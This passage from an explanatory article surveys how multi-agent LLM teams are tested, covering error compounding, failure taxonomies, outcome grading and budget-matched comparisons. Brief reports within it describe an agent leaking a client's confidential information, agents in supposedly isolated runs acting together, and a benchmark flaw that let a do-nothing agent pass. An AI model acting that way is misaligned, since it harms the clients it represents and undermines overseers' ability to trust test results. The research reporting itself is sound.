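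| The system's tools and connections are fixed before use | The agent may gain tools or add other agents later | The orchestrator adds a third searcher |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences carry forward, and stored memory can change the agent | Searcher A reuses notes from an earlier run |

The first assumption matters most for reducing the number of tests. Richard and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that proposes new assignments for military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit protecting the main force, an hour before that force is due to attack. A tester who sorts proposals by type would class both as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

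All four problems arise with a single agent. A team makes the second one worse, because other agents write much of what each agent reads. The tester can choose the question that goes to the orchestrator, but not the figures that reach the checker. Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from documents, with some help from expert interviews, and did not measure how often the problems cause a test to miss a fault.

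Recent work that Richard and colleagues review uses rules about safety, order or changes of state to define classes of acceptable trajectories, rather than classes of inputs. For the revenue team, a rule might require the checker to see both figures before approving them. The searchers could work in any order and still satisfy this rule, so the tester would not need to treat each order separately.

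### What twelve teams did in practice

The number of possible trajectories that actually occur depends on how evenly an agent spreads its choices. If searcher A takes one option 90% of the time at each of its ten steps, its most common trajectory will account for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its runs. For two such agents, the most common combination of choices will account for only 12%, though a few trajectories would still be much more common than the rest. Measuring how evenly real teams spread their choices requires repeated runs.

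In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such runs with 12 teams of three to six agents, and each team completed at least 20. MAESTRO is a software suite that runs different teams through a common interface and records their calls, costs and failures. The teams were mostly official examples for popular agent-building tools, including a travel planner, a stock researcher and a marketing team, so they work, but companies don't necessarily rely on them.

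Two measures compare the runs in pairs. Both treat a call from one agent to another as a link with a direction, such as orchestrator → searcher A. The Jaccard similarity compares the sets of links, E₁ and E₂, that occur in two runs:

J = (links in both E₁ and E₂) ÷ (links in either E₁ or E₂)

It ignores the order of the calls and how often each one occurs. The other measure compares the ordered lists of calls, S₁ and S₂, by finding their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed:

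L = (length of the longest common subsequence) ÷ (length of the longer list)

Suppose the revenue team makes five calls in each of two runs:

| Call | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator → searcher A | Orchestrator → searcher B |
| 2 | Orchestrator → searcher B | Orchestrator → searcher A |
| 3 | Searcher A → checker | Searcher B → checker |
| 4 | Searcher B → checker | Searcher A → checker |
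| 5 | Checker → orchestrator | Checker → orchestrator |

Both runs contain the same five links, so J is 1. At most three calls appear in the same order in both, for example the two involving searcher A and the final one, so L is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, even though nothing important has changed.

Across the 12 teams, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.86 and the average LCS similarity was 0.65. Ma, Chen and colleagues conclude that who calls whom is largely stable, but the order of the calls often varies. The travel planner scored 1.0 on both measures because its agents speak in fixed turns. Neither measure covers the content of the messages, so these scores don't show whether the planner gave the same advice each time.

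The order of calls depended more on the team's design than on the choice of model. Ma, Chen and colleagues gave the same tasks to three designs and compared the order of calls between runs with different models. The average LCS similarity was 0.97 for CRAG, which retrieves documents and checks their relevance before answering, 0.54 for a design that searches a tree of possible solutions, and 0.47 for one that makes a plan, carries it out and revises it. The figure for CRAG is hard to reconcile with another passage in *MAESTRO*, which names CRAG as a team whose order of calls varies a lot. A minority of unusual runs might explain part of the conflict, because the 0.97 summarises medians and the other comparison uses means, but *MAESTRO* does not discuss it.

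The averages may also overstate how much a team varies on one task. The comparisons group runs by team, model or setting, not explicitly by task, so some of the variation could come from differences between tasks.

How much a team's runs vary also depends on its task. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same coding team in two sessions, with identical instructions and the same model. Researchers compared the average number of messages per run under 27 matched conditions for each of two tasks. After correction for the number of comparisons, no condition differed significantly between sessions on a task whose parts formed a chain, while 13 of the 27 did on a task with its work distributed among the agents. The chained task had the longer gap between sessions, so the passage of time does not explain the result. The result fits the counting argument, since work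 that must happen in sequence allows fewer possible orders.

### Which differences matter

The number and order of messages don't show whether a difference between runs affected the answer. The two revenue runs above are equally good, but their LCS similarity is only 0.6. Jaccard similarity can fail to distinguish a failed run from a successful one. In some runs of the plan-and-revise design, one agent found the correct answer, but the agent revising the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. Repeating the same calls adds no new links, so such a run can have the same set of links as a successful one.

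*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tried to separate harmful from harmless variation in single agents. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 short office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order (average similarity 0.87), but less consistent in the details they gave the tools, such as search terms and dates (0.69). Their final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

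A model was more likely to succeed at a task when it used tools in a consistent sequence. Model-task pairs with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Consistency in the details had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan concludes that failures concentrate where the choice of tools differs, and that differences in the details are harmless.

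The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figures make it look. A run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so a missing call affected both the consistency score and the success rate. Difficult or vague tasks could also have caused both inconsistency and failure. Details can matter too, since a searcher that asks for the wrong year's revenue will get the wrong answer even though it called the right tool.

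The 0.87 for single agents and the 0.65 for MAESTRO's teams don't show that teams vary more, because the tasks, models and measures differ. Yagubyan counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. For the two revenue runs, this gives 0.4, while the LCS measure gives 0.6. MAESTRO also records calls between agents, which a single agent doesn't make.

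No published study appears to compare how much teams and single agents vary on matched tasks, so it is unclear how much of a team's variation goes beyond the randomness that Bjarnason and colleagues found in single agents. A fair comparison would give both the same model, tools, tasks and budget, and run each many times. It would also use a measure that applies to both, such as the share of tasks on which some runs succeed and others fail.

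## Why testing each agent separately is not enough

A developer can avoid dealing with a team's many possible trajectories by testing its agents one at a time. For the revenue team, the developer could ask the searchers for revenues that are already known, give the checker lists of figures with planted mistakes, and have the orchestrator divide up a question and add two numbers. Even if all four agents pass, the team may still fail to answer $65 million.

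That conclusion assumes that the test inputs resemble what each agent receives from the other agents, that the agents' errors are independent, and that their messages leave out nothing important.

There is good evidence that capable agents don't guarantee a capable team. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations, varying the model and how the agents worked together while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. A team with an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, agents that worked independently did 70.0% worse than a single agent.

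### How errors compound

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and a single unrepaired error spoils the answer. The chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so a team can fail most of the time even though every agent is right 95% of the time. Greater reliability only postpones the problem. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that steps with 99% reliability give a 90.4% chance of success over 10 steps but only 36.6% over 100.

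Most teams repair some of their errors. If a checker reviews every step, catches 80% of the errors and always gets them fixed, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The result depends heavily on how good the checker is:

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Chance that a 20-step run succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 40% | 54% |
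| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% |

Patel and colleagues assume that errors at different steps are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that their calculation holds as a lower bound under a weaker assumption, that each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct when all earlier steps were correct. Testing an agent separately approximately measures this chance, because the test normally supplies correct inputs.

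Li and colleagues use the same bound to decide how many steps may pass between checks. If p is the reliability of a step and τ is the lowest acceptable chance that a whole stretch is correct, the longest stretch is

L* = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps.

The team may do better than calculated if errors are not independent. Some questions are hard for every agent, so errors may cluster in a few runs while the other runs have none. In the extreme case, where each run gets all 20 steps right or all 20 wrong, the team succeeds 95% of the time.

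Shared errors do more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or architecture, or if both are accurate. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. The study didn't test models reviewing each other's work, so it doesn't measure how much a shared model weakens a checker. Suppose a checker catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the errors made by a searcher built on the same model. The team would then succeed 54% of the time, not the 82% predicted from the checker's results on planted errors.

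Voting has the same weakness. If five agents each have a 5% error rate and err independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Patel and colleagues justify the assumption of independence by giving each agent a different random seed and temperature, although their design also uses different models. A new seed won't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If all five agents make the same mistake in 1% of cases, the vote will be wrong at least 1% of the time.

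Errors also add up when agents work in parallel. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents handle separate parts of a task and err independently, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. If two searchers each have a 5% error rate, the team's failure rate is 9.75%. The limit is lower if a central agent catches some errors before combining the results.

In their traces, Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose agents worked independently, but by 4.4 in teams with an orchestrator. If the orchestrator's checks alone explained the difference, they would have to stop about three-quarters of the errors.

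### What agents receive from each other

When tested alone, the checker receives figures that a developer prepared, but in the team it receives whatever the searchers write, which may be a confident report based on very little. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case, in which the later agents in a pipeline for estimating probabilities committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

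Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, tested how much an orchestrator's behaviour depends on its teammates' work. Their orchestrator directed seven workers, which they call executors, on 679 tasks. At each step they measured its uncertainty about which worker to call next:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator chooses worker i. They then fitted a curve to how H changed during a run. The coefficient for the curve's initial swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when they replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct ones, and rose to 9.85 when they added faults to the outputs.

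These coefficients are hard to interpret, since with seven workers the uncertainty can't exceed log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. They also don't measure how often the orchestrator made mistakes. But they suggest that an orchestrator behaves very differently when it is tested separately on clean inputs than when it receives its teammates' real outputs.

Zhu and colleagues also scored steps and tasks separately. Each task had several checkpoints, which were intermediate results such as the name of a film's director. Step success was the share of all checkpoints the team got right, while a task succeeded only if the team got every one of its checkpoints right.

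| Orchestrator | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 60.83% | 29.31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.33% | 44.14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.61% | 29.55% |
| GPT-5 | 25.11% | 11.71% |

Claude got more checkpoints right than Gemini, but Gemini completed many more tasks. This can happen because task success depends on how the errors are spread across tasks. Suppose two orchestrators each attempt two tasks, with four checkpoints per task, and each misses four checkpoints in total. If one orchestrator misses all four in the same task, it still completes the other task, while an orchestrator that misses two in each task completes neither.

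The workers used the same kinds of model throughout, so the differences come mainly from the orchestrator. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it orchestrated. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and reasons better, but it did worse. Zhu and colleagues think its long reasoning crowded out the instructions and reports it needed to follow. When they lowered its reasoning effort, its step success rose to 30.2%. The models date from 2025 and the tasks are partly synthetic, so newer orchestrators may not have this weakness.

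Few tests provide both scores. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that most of the popular benchmarks were designed for single agents. When a team takes such a test, the score doesn't show how much work its agents duplicated or how they recovered when one failed.

Agents can also lose correct information when they pass it on in messages. Kim and colleagues note that agents on a team have to compress what they know into messages because each has its own history. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the orchestrator reviews each worker's output, writes a summary, and then plans the next step from the summary alone. If a searcher reported that a revenue figure covered only nine months and the summary left this out, the orchestrator would plan as if the figure covered a full year. The searcher would still pass its own test, because the evaluator would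 read its full report.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how teams of agents fail. Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They started without a list of expected failures, labelled what they saw, compared the labels across systems, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in new traces. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

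Three annotators then tested the definitions by independently labelling five traces at a time. After each round they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This shows that people who have worked on the definitions together can apply them consistently, though newcomers might agree less. In a further round on two systems that had not been used to develop the list, kappa was 0.79.

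Cemri and colleagues next had OpenAI's o1 model label 1,642 traces from seven systems. Compared with the human experts, o1 had an accuracy of 94% and a kappa of 0.77. The two figures differ because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators would often agree by chance. The final list, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
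|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Not keeping to the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting inconsistently with its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Making an assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
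| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding important information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of the labelled failures, not of the runs. Other works sometimes quote older figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups, based on just over 200 traces.

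The shares may not apply to teams in general. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, three of the seven systems, supplied 83% of the traces, and Cemri and colleagues found that different systems fail in different ways. AppWorld often ended too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. The models were mainly GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are much weaker than today's.

ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, produced a chess program that compiled and passed its review but had bugs, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall objective, ChatDev's success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

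Newer models also have trouble with verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to three of them and finds that incorrect verification best distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Since this fault also occurs in successful runs, finding it in a failed run doesn't prove it caused the failure.

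Good individual scores are weak evidence that a team will succeed, and a team can give good answers even while its agents ignore their roles. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) used software to design teams for one subject, then tested them on others. A team designed for legal questions answered 41.8% of science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% achieved by a team designed for science. But the legal team's score for keeping to distinct roles was only 22% of what it had been on legal questions. In one example, an agent meant to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation. The paper concludes that the individual models were often strong enough to answer without useful teamwork. A good team score is therefore weak evidence that each agent did its job.

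### When agents keep their own secrets

The agents in MAST's traces work for the same user. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that represent different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, and could learn what the others knew only by messaging them. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It identifies 20 failure modes in four groups:

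| Group | Number of modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead agent never contacts an agent that has a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistency | 5 | The lead submits its work before an agent it has contacted replies |
| Verification | 4 | An agent notices a contradiction but doesn't act on it |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | An agent reveals its client's confidential information |

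Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but otherwise checked claims only when the scenario's rules forced them to. In one run, the only agent with web access tried its built-in tool twice, was refused, and told the others that it had no access. They believed it, and the team scored zero. In another run, an agent in the same position made the request from the command line and found the answer. Testing each agent's tools might not have revealed the problem, because the agent had access but didn't discover it.

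Some of the failures depend on team size. The lead agent became more likely to submit its work too early as the number of agents grew, because it had more replies to wait for, and testing the lead alone could not have shown this.

A joint result can also hide one agent's misconduct. In one of the scenarios, a dispute over a service failure, a client's agent and a vendor's agent filed matching $24,000 settlements, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

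Shekkizhar and colleagues used automated tagging to search the traces, and people verified the most important findings. They may have missed some failures, and they make no claim about how often each kind occurs. Their results also apply most directly to agents with separate clients. In an ordinary team, the developer can give every agent access to the same files and has no reason to keep one client's secrets from another.

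### Is a long run by one agent any different?

Much of this also applies to a single agent that works for a long time. The compounding calculation depends on the number of steps, however many agents take them. Measurements of single agents fit it quite well. Li and colleagues cite the evaluator METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 55 minutes. If its chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, it should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate of about 20 minutes.

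A single agent can also receive bad inputs from its own earlier steps. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which a model's past mistakes made further mistakes more likely, although Qwen3 remained fairly stable over 100 turns when it could reason before answering. When a single agent reviews its own work, the checker is prone to all the same errors. If the agent's context fills up, it may have to work from a summary, as an orchestrator does.

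MAST is a taxonomy of multi-agent failures, but few of the failures it labels strictly require a second agent, which supports this objection. Only two of its 14 failure modes do, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, and together they make up less than 3% of the labelled failures. Including failures to keep to a role, ask for clarification or continue a conversation brings the total to about 13%. Even in the category for misalignment between agents, the most common failure is an agent acting inconsistently with its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent.

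But these labels describe what went wrong more than why. An agent may repeat a search because it forgot the result, which could also happen to an agent working alone, or because its teammate never passed the result on. Cemri and colleagues warn that failures with different causes can look alike. The 3% is therefore a low estimate of the trouble that teamwork causes, and MAST doesn't provide a better one.

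Teams probably differ from long single-agent runs mostly in degree, but a few difficulties occur only in teams. A single agent may overlook a fact in its own context, whereas a team may have all the facts it needs without any one agent having them all. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, the lead agent said that an expert's report had not been provided, although a teammate it never contacted had it. The statement made sense given what the lead had seen, so an evaluator would have to inspect the teammate's files to discover that it was wrong.

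Handoffs require summaries from the start of a run, even when every agent has plenty of room in its context. The agent that receives a summary may not be able to tell that anything is missing. But a single agent that still has its full history can look back at the original page.

Agents that act at the same time can also interfere with each other, a problem that doesn't arise when one agent takes one step at a time. For example, a searcher may send a correction just after the orchestrator has submitted its answer, even though both agents would have passed their own tests. Testing agents separately may also fail to keep them isolated. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in supposedly isolated runs had acted together.

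Finally, when a team fails, more agents could be at fault. Suppose the checker approves the wrong figure for company A without seeing the page it came from. The fault may lie with the searcher for not including the page, the checker for not asking for it, or the orchestrator for not telling them both to use it. In a separate study of four systems, Zhu and colleagues' annotators attributed 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this share is high partly because an orchestrator often tries to recover from a worker's mistake. If the recovery fails, the annotator may blame the orchestrator for a problem that began with the worker.

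## Judging the final result first

When a team of agents fails, people may disagree about which agent was at fault. Evaluators usually check whether the team got the right result before they take up that question. They have good reasons for this, but developers need to know much more about a team than its final result.

### What counts as the result

If a run ends in the state sₙ and y is the team's final answer, an end-to-end evaluation gives it a grade of the form

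grade = g(y, sₙ)

The formula doesn't include the actions a₁ to aₙ, so two runs that end with the same answer and the same state get the same grade, even if one took five steps and the other took five hundred.

Answering the revenue question changes nothing, so the answer of $65 million is the whole outcome. In Anthropic's flight-booking example, the outcome is the reservation, and the agent's message is only a claim that the flight was booked. A team makes more of these claims, because the worker that books the flight reports to the orchestrator, which then reports to the user, and both reports may be wrong. WebArena, a test for agents that use a browser, therefore checks whether the site's records contain an order, not just whether a confirmation page appeared.

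The grader should also look for changes that the task didn't call for. If two workers each book the same flight, a grader that only looks for a reservation will pass the run. Comparing the whole database with the expected final state would catch the duplicate. τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, checks the final state of a database or of the customer's device. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) mentions a reported flaw in the original version, τ-bench. Some of its tasks required no change to the database and had no check on the agent's reply, so an agent that did nothing would pass.

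### Why evaluators start there

An evaluator can often recognise a right answer without knowing the right way to reach it, which is a reason to judge the final result first. But this only works if the evaluator can say what a good result is. That is easy for the revenue question but harder for a market report, because experts may disagree about whether the report is complete.

Grading the result also avoids penalising an agent for taking an unexpected route, assuming the user doesn't care about the route. It can still penalise an unexpected result. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution, but failed the test as written.

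An answer key also still works after the system changes. Suppose a developer gives the checker's job to the orchestrator and adds a third searcher. A reference list of steps would be out of date, but the right answer would still be $65 million, so the developer could compare the old and new teams on the same test. This matters more for teams than for single agents because a team has more parts to rearrange. The key will be wrong, however, if the facts change, for example if company A restates its revenue.

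The remaining reason is that changes made early in development often have large effects, which show up in a small number of results.

### How Anthropic tested its research system

Anthropic relied on this last reason when it built its research system, in which a lead agent plans the work and starts subagents that search in parallel. According to its June 2025 account, the developers began with about 20 queries that represented real use. They argued that a few test cases are enough to detect the large gains possible at that stage, such as a hypothetical rise in the success rate from 30% to 80% after a prompt change.

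The arithmetic supports them. The formula that required 8,500 runs to tell 31% from 33% gives

n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5² ≈ 12

queries for each version. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, but stricter versions give about 18, which is still below 20. Detecting an improvement from 30% to 40% would take about 350 queries per version, so 20 queries are enough only while the improvements are very large. Anthropic's later guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and using larger and harder tests as the agent matures.

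Research reports have no single correct wording, so Anthropic used a model judge with a rubric. The rubric covered factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality, and whether the agents had used the right tools a reasonable number of times. The judge gave scores from 0 to 1 and a pass-or-fail verdict. Judging tool use requires information about the run itself, so the evaluation was not purely end-to-end.

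The developers also tried several judges, each grading one component, but found a single judge more consistent and closer to human opinion. Anthropic's later guide instead recommends a separate judge for each criterion. Neither document gives figures, so a developer would have to try both.

People testing the system found a problem that the automated tests had missed. Early versions preferred content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank highly in searches) to better sources such as academic papers. The developers then added advice on source quality to the prompts. A report based on content farms can still be correct, so a grader who checked only the facts might have passed it.

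### Checkpoints for long tasks

In a long task, a final pass or fail gives a developer little information. For agents that change records over many turns, Anthropic recommends judging the final state. In complex cases, it also recommends adding checkpoints, which test for an intermediate state without prescribing the steps that lead to it.

The revenue task could have two checkpoints, one for each company's figure in the team's notes. In the failed run where searcher A reports $30 million, the team passes the checkpoint for company B and fails the one for company A. The developer can then focus on searcher A and its instructions without having to judge the individual searches.

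Checkpoints also allow partial credit. Weinmeister, in *A Practical Guide to Evaluating Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories*, a post for Google AI on the programmers' site DEV Community, proposes giving a failed run credit for the furthest checkpoint it reached. This suits an agent that works through a task in order. In a team, searcher B may finish before searcher A has found anything, so there may be no single furthest checkpoint, and counting the checkpoints the team passed makes more sense.

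A checkpoint is a fair test only if every good run passes through it. If a searcher found an article that gave the two companies' combined revenue, the team could correctly answer $65 million without recording a figure for company A. It is therefore better to use a missed checkpoint as a clue to what went wrong than to fail a run that reached the right answer.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, checks both whether its customer-service agents solved the user's problem and whether they performed as expected at key checkpoints. Testing them this way before deployment requires a realistic simulation with databases, business rules and artificial customers, and building it is a large part of the work.

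### What companies do in practice

Many companies have no fixed set of test tasks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the developers of 20 agent systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their systems without a set of tasks and expected outputs, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The other five had built their own test sets.

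Ma, Chen and colleagues, who built the MAESTRO evaluation suite, slightly distort these figures by citing them as showing that nearly 75% of companies with multi-agent systems in production evaluate without benchmarks. The interviews covered agents in general, and 20 groups is too small a sample to give a reliable percentage for the industry.

The survey also asked how practitioners check their agents' work, and 31 of those with deployed systems answered:

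| Method | Share using it |
|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% |
| A model judges them | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human checking. The survey had no question about whether they judged results or individual steps. However, Pan and colleagues describe human checking as experts, operators or users validating outputs, which is closer to judging results.

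Checking the result is easier when runs are short. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, so the person sees the result of a small part of the task and can stop an error from spreading. But some results take a long time to arrive. The developers of an insurance agent learned about its errors only from later financial losses or from delays in approving patients' treatment.

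### Comparing a team with a single agent

Evaluators also use outcomes to decide whether a team is worth building. Anthropic found that a team with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal research test. The gain is relative, so it could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 40% to 76%.

The team probably also used far more computing power. In Anthropic's data, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as chats, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens for the task.

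An equal-budget test would have let the single agent use as much compute as the team, perhaps by writing four reports and having a judge choose the best. Anthropic doesn't report such a test. The team might still have won, since several agents can hold more information across their separate contexts than one agent can in its own. But the 90.2% doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agents working together.

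Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects:

team's gain over one attempt = coordination effect + budget effect

The coordination effect is the team's score minus the score of a single agent with the same budget. The budget effect is how much that single agent's score improves when it uses the extra budget instead of making only one attempt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), who had five agents answer questions and then debate them. On average, one agent answering once got 67.0% right, the debating team got 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' initial answers, taken before they read each other's messages, got 74.7%. Debate appears to help when the team is compared only with a single agent, but the extra answers added nearly eight points and the debate then lost about three of them. The vote also required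 less computation, because the team produced those five answers before it began to debate.

*PACE* applies the same comparison to earlier studies. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent, but in 53 of these it no longer led when the single agent could answer repeatedly and combine the answers. Most of those 53 leads had been small enough to be noise. Across the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined, teams scored on average 4.2 points below single agents that used repeated answers or a matched budget. We can't infer from this how often teams help in general, because the nine studies were not a random sample and six were sceptical audits.

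The budgets don't have to match exactly. Suppose a team scores 60% using 100,000 tokens. If a single agent scores 62% with 80,000 tokens, coordination has brought no benefit at that budget. If the single agent scores 55% with 80,000 tokens, the comparison is inconclusive, because it might reach 60% with another 20,000. To show a gain, the team has to beat a single agent that used at least as many tokens.

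Counting agents is a poor way to match budgets, because agents that read each other's messages use extra tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the debate costs as much as

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers. Here r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the tokens in its prompt. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. Comparing this team with a vote over five answers would give the team more than four times the budget.

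Systems can also differ in resources other than tokens. *PACE* lists six resources, including money, elapsed time and the number of tool calls, and calls for the evaluator to choose which ones to match before seeing the results. A team that costs more may still be worth using if the user is in a hurry. Anthropic found that parallel work cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90%.

### Equal budgets and unequal information

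There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well on an equal budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's members pass on from the same material. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

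The symbol I stands for the amount of information one variable gives about another. Processing C into messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal agent with access to C would therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so a team may catch up with a single agent by splitting or filtering the material. The argument also applies only when the single agent has everything in its context, which is impossible if the team reads more web pages than one agent can hold.

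Tran and Kiela compared five team designs with a single agent on questions that require several linked facts. Each team and the single agent had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes as it reasons before answering. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. Even this comparison was hard to keep equal, because a single call to one of Google's Gemini 2.5 models often produced much less visible reasoning than the budget allowed, while a team, which made several calls, produced more.

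Yang and Shi ran a similar test in customer service, with about 7,950 simulated conversations. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator, an agent that worked on the database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the team's output tokens, based on how many the single agent had used. They didn't match total tokens because the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on the total would mostly have penalised the team for reading the same instructions several times.

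On average, the team scored 28 percentage points lower than the single agent. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The result also counts against a rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues, who found that teams tend to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

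However, the team was seriously handicapped. Its orchestrator was never given the descriptions of the database tools, and the agent receiving its instructions for database changes failed to carry out about three-quarters of them exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix the team and repeat the test if this happened, but they didn't repeat it on the full set of tasks. Their result shows that this team was worse than a single agent, but it's weaker evidence about well-built teams. Kim and colleagues found an 80.8% gain on financial analysis, also with a matched budget, so some teams do outperform a single agent.

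In theory, a team has its best chance when each agent holds information that the others lack, but the agents still have to share it. In one experiment in *PACE*, a debating team based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved 18.2% of puzzles in which the information was split among the agents, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent using the same model and given all the information solved 92.5%, with about a thirtieth of the tokens.

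### A team that wins

Theorem proving gives a clearer case in favour of teams. *MAESTRO: Agentic Formal Proof Development by Coordination* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the evaluation suite of the same name, describes a system whose agents write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several provers work in parallel and report why their attempts failed, while a coordinator reads the reports and revises the plan. Grading the outcome is unusually reliable here because Lean accepts or rejects the finished proof regardless of how the agents found it.

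They compared the system with an ordinary coding agent that used the same model. One of their tests was FATE-X, which has 100 difficult algebra problems. They repeated the runs to see how much the results varied:

| Model | Strongest run by one agent | Weakest run by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80 solved | 91 solved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 solved | 84 solved |

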